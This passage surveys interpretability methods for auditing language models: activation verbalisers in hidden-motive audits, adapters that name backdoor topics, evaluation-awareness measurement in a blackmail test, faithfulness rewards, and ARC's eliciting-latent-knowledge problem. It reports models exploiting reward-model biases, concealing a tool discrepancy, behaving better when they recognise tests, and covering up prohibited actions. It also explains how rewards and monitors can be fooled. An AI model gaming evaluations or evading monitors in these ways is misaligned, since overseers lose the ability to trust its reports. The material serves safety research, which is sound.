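The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original experiment. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It had to list as many odd behaviours as it could find and identify their common cause. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew these biases were a documented phenomenon.

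The success rates without training data come from Anthropic's announcement:

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 3% | 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only, which included the invented study | search alone worked well | no improvement |
| All training data | worse than with pretraining data only | improved |

SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of a reward-model bias. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that an agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose data left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on the model's data may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In their own test, both the SAE and the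 NLA were trained only on general data.

Agents did better with less data because they seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training. They mostly searched those stages when they had all the data. When they had only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, so the researchers describe NLAs as almost a distraction in that condition. An NLA is therefore most useful when an investigator has no data that would reveal the behaviour or is looking in the wrong place.

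In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found this behaviour described as one of the "known reward model biases". The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen with its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

It is unclear whether that connection came from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights contained the invented study. It might have detected chocolate in a recipe and added the rest from those weights, as other verbalisers did with facts about invented people. An auditor would still learn something true, because the weights were copied from the target, but the description would be weaker evidence that the target was representing reward-model bias as it wrote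 the recipe.

The NLAs for a later layer count against this explanation, because they missed the motive even though they presumably started from the same weights and often mentioned particular biases. Earlier work had likewise found features for reward-model bias in the middle of the network but not in later layers. A verbaliser based on ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a cleaner test, since its weights would contain no information about the study.

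The choice of layer also gave the auditor some help that would be missing in a real investigation. The researchers placed both tools just before the middle of the network because the earlier work had located the reward-model feature there.

The researchers also changed the marking scheme. The earlier version gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. That seems fair, because an NLA without training data could hardly have won otherwise, but it makes the results hard to compare with older ones. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the scheme until the automatic grader agreed with them, then left it unchanged for all the runs.

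Even with an NLA, more than 85% of audits without training data failed. An investigator could run more of them. If each has a 12% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.12)^{10}\approx 0.72$$

The investigator would then have ten reports and no known answer to show which, if any, was right. Repeated audits are useful only if the investigator has another way to check the results.

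### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An NLA reads one activation at a time, so it can reveal a trait only where the trait affects that activation. To find out what fine-tuning did to the model as a whole, Goel and colleagues train a model to answer questions about the difference between its original and fine-tuned weights.

They first make many fine-tuned models $M_i$, each with a trait $y_i$ that they have chosen. Then they train a single *adapter* $A$, a small set of additional weights that works with any of these models. With the adapter added, the model should answer a question $q_i$ about its own training correctly:

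$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q_i)$$

Here $M_i\oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter applied, and $P$ is the probability that this combined model assigns to the correct answer. Because the researchers choose each trait before training it in, they can make as many correct answers as their resources allow.

In the main experiment, each model had a favourite topic that it brought up only after a trigger. One began talking about basketball whenever a message started with "Your SEP code is 432" and answered normally otherwise. The researchers made 4,760 such models, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on news stories about a single event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. A judge model scored the answers out of 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

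| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapter for hidden topics was not given the triggers for the models it described, yet it did about as well as a method that used the trigger to ask 20 questions. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no triggers of that kind. The adapter therefore generalized fairly well within one kind of trait, but each adapter did little better on the other task than asking the fine-tuned model directly. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to training data that was too small and too uniform.

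The fine-tuning was also simpler than usual. For the hidden topics, it changed each affected weight matrix $W$ by the product of just two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. An input $x$ to that matrix then gives

$$W'x=Wx+u\,(v\cdot x)$$

so the change adds the same direction $u$ every time, by an amount that depends on how well $x$ matches $v$. The adapter also worked on larger changes of this kind. When fine-tuning could alter every weight freely, it still did well on Gemma3-4B but worse on Qwen3-4B. Real fine-tuning often changes many behaviours at once, which these experiments did not test.

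A separate adapter, trained to report the trigger instead of the topic, got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, which is what guessing among a thousand codes would produce. A model may only need to set off its hidden behaviour and report the result to name the topic, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from whatever detects it. The researchers compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program might print "yes", but very hard to find an input that makes it do so. They acknowledge that this explanation is partly speculation.

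Thousands of correct three-digit answers were available for training, so neither a shortage of answers nor a lack of words explains the failure. The model can evidently use information that this kind of training did not teach it to report. The success with topics is also limited, because "basketball" describes what the model writes about but not how a code in the prompt leads to it. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether the adapter reads the changed weights or the unusual activations those weights produce.

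Some newer work ties the change to particular components. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the text, so they examine both what activates it and what it adds. The neurons helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours that had been trained into the models. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that holds widely, labels written for the original model could help explain the fine-tuned one.

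They then looked at models that researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This finding is closer to a description of a mechanism than the name of a hidden topic is, because it concerns how the model's behaviour changed. Two models could give equally bad answers even if only one of them still contained the knowledge.

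### Three cases with no planted answer

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and nobody knew the right answers in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested, and these checks support some parts of each account better than others.

Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a message written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only plausible cue in the message, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also counted language names in descriptions from five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared early and often, while other foreign languages were hardly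 mentioned.

The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native speaker of the other language. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. The result is strong because the hypothesis led to training data that the NLA could not have created. But it supports the explanation of where the behaviour came from more than the claim about what the model inferred about the user. The same faulty examples could have taught the model to prepare a Russian reply in response to certain cues, without representing anything about the user's native language.

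In the second case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 had to use the tool, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the question, and the final answer drew on the tool's result but more strongly on these features.

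The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This is plausible, but the graph shows only where the number came from, not whether "deception" accurately described anything in the model.

The third case was *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to replace it, and researchers check whether it attempts blackmail. In one conversation, it declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but an NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario".

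To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader look for evaluation awareness in their descriptions. Two of them marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. They counted a conversation as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions was. This makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, independently of the others, the share of conversations counted as aware would be

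$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

These rates therefore need to be compared with those in ordinary use. The measure flagged two (4%) of 50 coding conversations from inside Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary use of its chatbot. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems.

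Because nobody can observe what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the belief should. They used three comparisons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and ordinary use | generally higher on evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from a direction for "being tested" | rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

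All three results fit a model that suspects it is being tested, but they also fit the simpler alternative that Šekrst and Geld raised, in which the model only registers that a prompt is written like an exam question. Realistic rewriting removes such wording, and ordinary conversations contain less of it. In the steering comparison, the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads. The change in the descriptions therefore shows that the verbaliser can detect the direction, but not that the model uses it as a belief about its situation.

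In the blackmail test, the model often said openly that it suspected a test, which gave a rough answer to check the NLA against. The NLA detected awareness less often than reading the output did, partly because 50 random tokens may miss a short passage in a response of several thousand. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's own statement did not mention a test. A lack of evaluation awareness in the descriptions is therefore poor evidence that the model is unaware. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

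They still prefer it to asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. A follow-up question can prompt the model to look for clues it had not considered, and the model may not answer honestly. A linear probe would also avoid both problems, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

### From planted traits to natural ones

A planted trait is useful as a test only if methods that find it also find traits that arise by accident. Anthropic calls the model with the hidden motive a toy model and interprets the results cautiously. It may have been an easy case. The synthetic documents described reward-model biases to the model in English before it learned to exploit them, whereas a habit that develops through ordinary reinforcement learning may never have been described in the training data. Fine-tuning on a narrow trait can also leave unusually strong traces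 in the activations, as earlier experiments with pirate speech suggested.

In other ways the planted motive was harder to find than a natural one might be, because the model had learned to conceal it and neither the NLA nor the SAE had trained on the documents behind it. The language-switching case shows that an NLA can also lead researchers to the source of a fault that nobody planted.

The natural cases can't establish a success rate, however, because the researchers chose them to illustrate what NLAs can do and don't report how many investigations the descriptions misled. Researchers can count failures with planted traits, but these may be the wrong kind of trait to test. A fairer test would plant traits without describing them in words, for example by rewarding a behaviour directly, and would set the layer and the questions before the auditor starts.

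Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours tests of this kind but warns against relying on them too much. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether. They recommend repeatedly asking how a method could pass a test without achieving the real goal, and replacing the test when that happens.

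### How laboratories use the descriptions

In that essay, published in December 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The researchers were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. One task they suggest is extracting a hidden goal planted in a model, which tests whether researchers understand what is going on inside it.

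Part of the reason was their experience with SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations, and found it hard to say what a smaller but still substantial error meant for understanding a model. The same question applies to an NLA's FVE. They learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. They concluded that SAEs are good at revealing things nobody was looking for, but that a purpose-built dataset usually works better once researchers know what they want to study.

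Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough to fix a practical problem. In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed no detailed description to do this, because the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAE features did no better. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that full reverse-engineering could eventually succeed, but they want it judged by what it achieves on such tasks.

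A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have taken harmful actions against real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

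Another reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations could reveal some of what the text leaves out.

Descriptions need to be more reliable for monitoring than for an investigation. An investigator who has time to check a false description can discard it. A monitor has to judge many conversations without a person checking each one, so if its descriptions omit a harmful plan, people may not look further. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

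## What would a reward have to test to make descriptions true?

A system that writes descriptions learns to write whatever earns its reward. Training therefore makes descriptions more truthful only if true ones earn more than false ones, and every reward that researchers have tried or proposed can give full marks to something false:

| Reward | What the description has to do | False description that can score as well as a true one |
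|---|---|---|
| Approval by a judge | convince a person or a model | "it carried the one", for a model that added along two parallel paths |
| Imitation of another method's labels | match the existing label | "years", where the existing label is wrong and the feature responds to any four-digit number |
| Simulation score | predict where a feature is active | "2000 and 2001", for a neuron active only on "2000", if the test texts never mention 2001 |
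| Reconstruction | let a second model rebuild the activation | "active on *sorry*; the model is estimating the reader's social class" |
| Prediction of outputs | predict answers to other inputs | "it uses signal *b*", for a network that uses signal *a*, if the two agree on every test input |
| Prediction of interventions | predict what happens after a change | "this part does nothing", for a part with a backup |

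Approval is the weakest of these, because a judge who can't see the mechanism can only assess whether the text sounds right. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing ways to train models to predict people's replies in conversation. Rewards from a language-model judge raised scores without improving predictions, while training directly on the real replies did improve them. For a mechanism, there is usually no equivalent of the real reply to train on.

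### Two signals that usually agree

Suppose that a network answers yes or no by copying a signal *a* in its input. A second signal, *b*, has the same value as *a* on 95 of 100 inputs, but the network ignores it. Here is how two descriptions of the network would do on three tests:

| Test | "It uses *a*" | "It uses *b*" |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answers to all 100 inputs | 100 right | 95 right |
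| Predict the answers to the 95 inputs where the signals agree | 95 right | 95 right |
| Flip *b* alone on each of the 100 inputs and predict whether the answer changes | 100 right | 0 right |

The false description predicts answers well because *b* agrees with *a* on 95% of inputs. If a reward tests each description on ten random inputs, the chance that the signals agree on all ten is $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, so the two descriptions usually earn the same reward. More inputs would help, but not if the signals agree on all the available data. Flipping *b* alone separates the descriptions on the first try, because "it uses *b*" implies that the answer will change, and it never does. Flipping both signals together would not separate them, since both descriptions imply a change.

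Researchers therefore have to choose test inputs carefully. Mayne and colleagues, whose predictive test pairs similar questions from real datasets, object to artificial changes such as random word insertions because these can produce inputs unlike natural ones. The concern is fair, but natural data may contain few cases where one of two related signals appears without the other, so a reward probably needs both natural and artificially changed inputs.

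Flipping *b* in the input also shows only which signal the answer depends on, not which internal state carries *a* or what later layers do with it.

### Rewards based on changed inputs

Three projects from 2026 trained language models with rewards of this kind. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for mentioning an inserted word exactly when that word changed its answer. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the answer changes, the explanation earns 1 for mentioning "secretly" and 0 for leaving it out. If the answer stays the same, the rewards are reversed. Insertions changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never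 mentioned them would earn only half of the possible reward.

When the inserted text was random words, training raised the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlations were 0.664 and 0.607.

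In a separate experiment, the models were trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at detecting this influence, but their explanations still often claimed that the word had no effect.

The reward counts a mention whenever a form of the inserted word appears, so "*secretly* made no difference" would apparently earn the full reward even when the word had decided the answer. Before training, the researchers also recorded which insertions changed the answer, and they did not update these records. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old records. Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve results on the other, except that Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints after training on random words.

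Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for written reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The original question might include a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the second model has to predict what the first would answer without the cue. When the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to include the cue's influence, and training favours the rewritten version.

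In tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential cues the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one case, the trained model reasoned that a woman was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion.

The gains were much smaller on varied questions without planted cues, at about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. The method also worked less well for cues *against* an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. On a combined measure of detections and false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts found no transfer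 between planted cues and the more varied questions. The models seem to have learned to disclose particular kinds of influence, which is useful but is not a general ability to explain themselves.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward agreement between what a model states about itself and what it does on separate prompts. They first trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. They then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own simulated flips. On coins left out of this second stage, the match between stated and simulated probabilities rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the correct probabilities did about as well, reaching 0.62.

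In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B stated rules for when it refuses requests. Another model read each rule and wrote requests that Llama would refuse if the rule was true. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards.

Without extra safeguards, the models often settled on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues partly prevented this by using a jury of models with different ethical outlooks, which are likely to disagree about what a vague rule requires. Training also needs both requests that the model refuses and requests that it complies with. Qwen3-8B complied so readily that its training data contained little to test a rule about refusal, much as inputs on which *a* and *b* always agree can't show which one a network uses.

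A reward for agreement can also make a description true by changing the model. When Pres and colleagues trained the behaviour to match the rules, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules didn't help an observer predict refusals any better than before. This training may be a good way to make a model safer, but researchers who want to describe a model as it is have to hold its behaviour fixed.

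All three rewards are based on how a model's behavior changes when its input changes. They can reveal that a model relied on a hidden hint, but Haiku's false claim that it carried the one when adding would still pass.

### Rewarding accurate recovery of the text

When a verbaliser describes an activation, researchers know at least one relevant fact, which is the text that produced it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use this to penalise invented details. Their system first rebuilds the text from a single activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. The reward is

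$$R=0.35\,G+0.35\,D+0.30\,A$$

where $G$ and $D$ measure how well the rebuilt text supports answers about the gist and the details, and $A$ measures how closely its names and numbers match the original's. For each activation, the system writes eight versions, and training makes a high-scoring version more probable relative to a low-scoring one.

When Qwen3-4B read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, training on both preferred and worse descriptions raised the average of its gist and detail scores from 0.389 to 0.624. The best competing verbaliser scored 0.492. Training only on the preferred descriptions barely helped, so the gain depended on the contrast with worse ones.

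Rewarding descriptions for getting the gist right can make their specific claims less accurate. In a smaller experiment, rewarding only the gist raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.363 but lowered the score for matching names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201.

On short summaries of patients' notes, the trained system invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for three other verbalisers. But the rate was already 6% before the reward was introduced, so the lower rate probably came from rebuilding the text instead of answering questions directly. The system also rarely gave the correct name, and its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as answering without any information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues' reward improves the recovery of content, but it can't test claims about what the activation does, because the original text doesn't contain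 the answer.

### Interventions inside the network

Researchers could test claims about internal causes by having a second model read a description and predict the result of an intervention on the target model. They would then reward the description according to how well the prediction matched the actual result. This would catch many errors that the other rewards miss, but it has weaknesses too.

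A reward that tests descriptions by removing parts of a network can be misled by backups. Suppose a network stores a value in two places, *x* and *y*, and reads *y* only if *x* is missing. Removing *x* leaves the answer unchanged, so the reward scores "*x* does nothing" above the true statement that the network normally reads *x*. Removing both places would reveal their role, but 1,000 candidate places form 499,500 pairs, and some backups may involve more than two places.

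Interventions can put a network into states it never normally enters, so a verbaliser trained on the results may learn to describe how the network reacts to being disturbed.

Testing descriptions with interventions also takes a lot of compute. Testing 100,000 activations with 20 interventions each requires two million runs of the target model. Researchers can reuse the results for many descriptions if they fix the interventions in advance, but a fixed set will not test every claim a verbaliser might make. Gradients can estimate the results with less compute, though Guo and colleagues found that these estimates usually failed for large changes.

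Some words, such as "believes", also have no agreed internal test. One researcher might expect a model that believes it is being tested to behave better, and another might expect it to answer questions about its situation differently. The reward would then depend on whose definition the grader used. A developer can avoid this by rewarding narrower claims, such as "suppressing this state makes refusals less common", but these leave out what many readers want to know.

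More than one description of a network may pass every intervention test that is practical to run. Small XOR networks, for example, had many valid explanations.

### When people cannot check the answer

The rewards discussed so far depend on someone being able to check whether a prediction was right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers cases where a model has information that people can't check.

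In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes given actions. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor must represent this trick in some form to forecast the picture correctly, but a person watching the forecast sees a safe diamond.

The researchers want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these. The *direct translator* translates the information in the predictor's internal states into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video.

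| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer from a person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | no | yes | yes |

In the first two cases, the reporters get the same reward. If the third case is in the training data with the watcher's mistaken answer, the human simulator gets more. What happened and what a person would believe are like the signals *a* and *b*, and the training data contain only cases where they agree. Separating them requires examples where people would be wrong but the trainer somehow knows the truth.

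Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions, like the one about the diamond, that are easy to understand and answer in plain English, so their problem is not a lack of words. However, they think the hardest cases will arise when the predictor's representation of the world has no simple match with human concepts, which makes the translation itself difficult.

### What became of the proposed solutions

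Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work however the predictor represented the world. They rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe a plausible case in which it would fail:

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Have a person secretly tamper with the vault and label the results | it reasons as well as possible with human concepts, and misses only tricks that humans could not understand |
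| Have AI assistants improve people's understanding | the predictor may learn facts that people and their assistants could not discover with similar computing power |
| Penalise complicated reporters | translating a huge, unfamiliar predictor may be more complicated than imitating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | imitating a person may also be quicker |
| Penalise contradictions between answers | it learns to give answers that look consistent |

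In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000. The winning ideas overcame the objections ARC had already published, but ARC found new counterexamples to them.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI system, usually to guess the predictor's activations. NLAs now use a similar reward. ARC objected that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. The false but useful wording that Dingeto later found in small models is an example of the second possibility.

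Another proposal was to test the reporter by intervening on the predictor. The trainer would make the smallest change to the predictor that switched the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", let the predictor continue, and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A dishonest reporter could treat any change at one unimportant spot in the predictor as a signal to answer as if the diamond were gone. It would pass the check by giving the answers a person would expect. To prevent this, researchers should choose the intervention without relying on the reporter, and measure its effect on the target model's behaviour instead of on the reporter's further answers.

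These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail on a real model. ARC sets a strict standard because it wants methods that keep working when AI systems understand far more than people do. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard exists.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered and rejected a similar proposal, in which each label came with a number rating the evaluator's quality. ARC objected that nothing in the training data determines how the model should behave for an evaluator better than any it has seen.

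The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the predictor's internal workings. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish a forecast of a safe diamond from a forecast of a fooled camera by how the predictor produces each one. This could raise an alarm without describing the difference in words. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes its main work as finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and using them to detect misalignment, and calls this "an ambitious bet".
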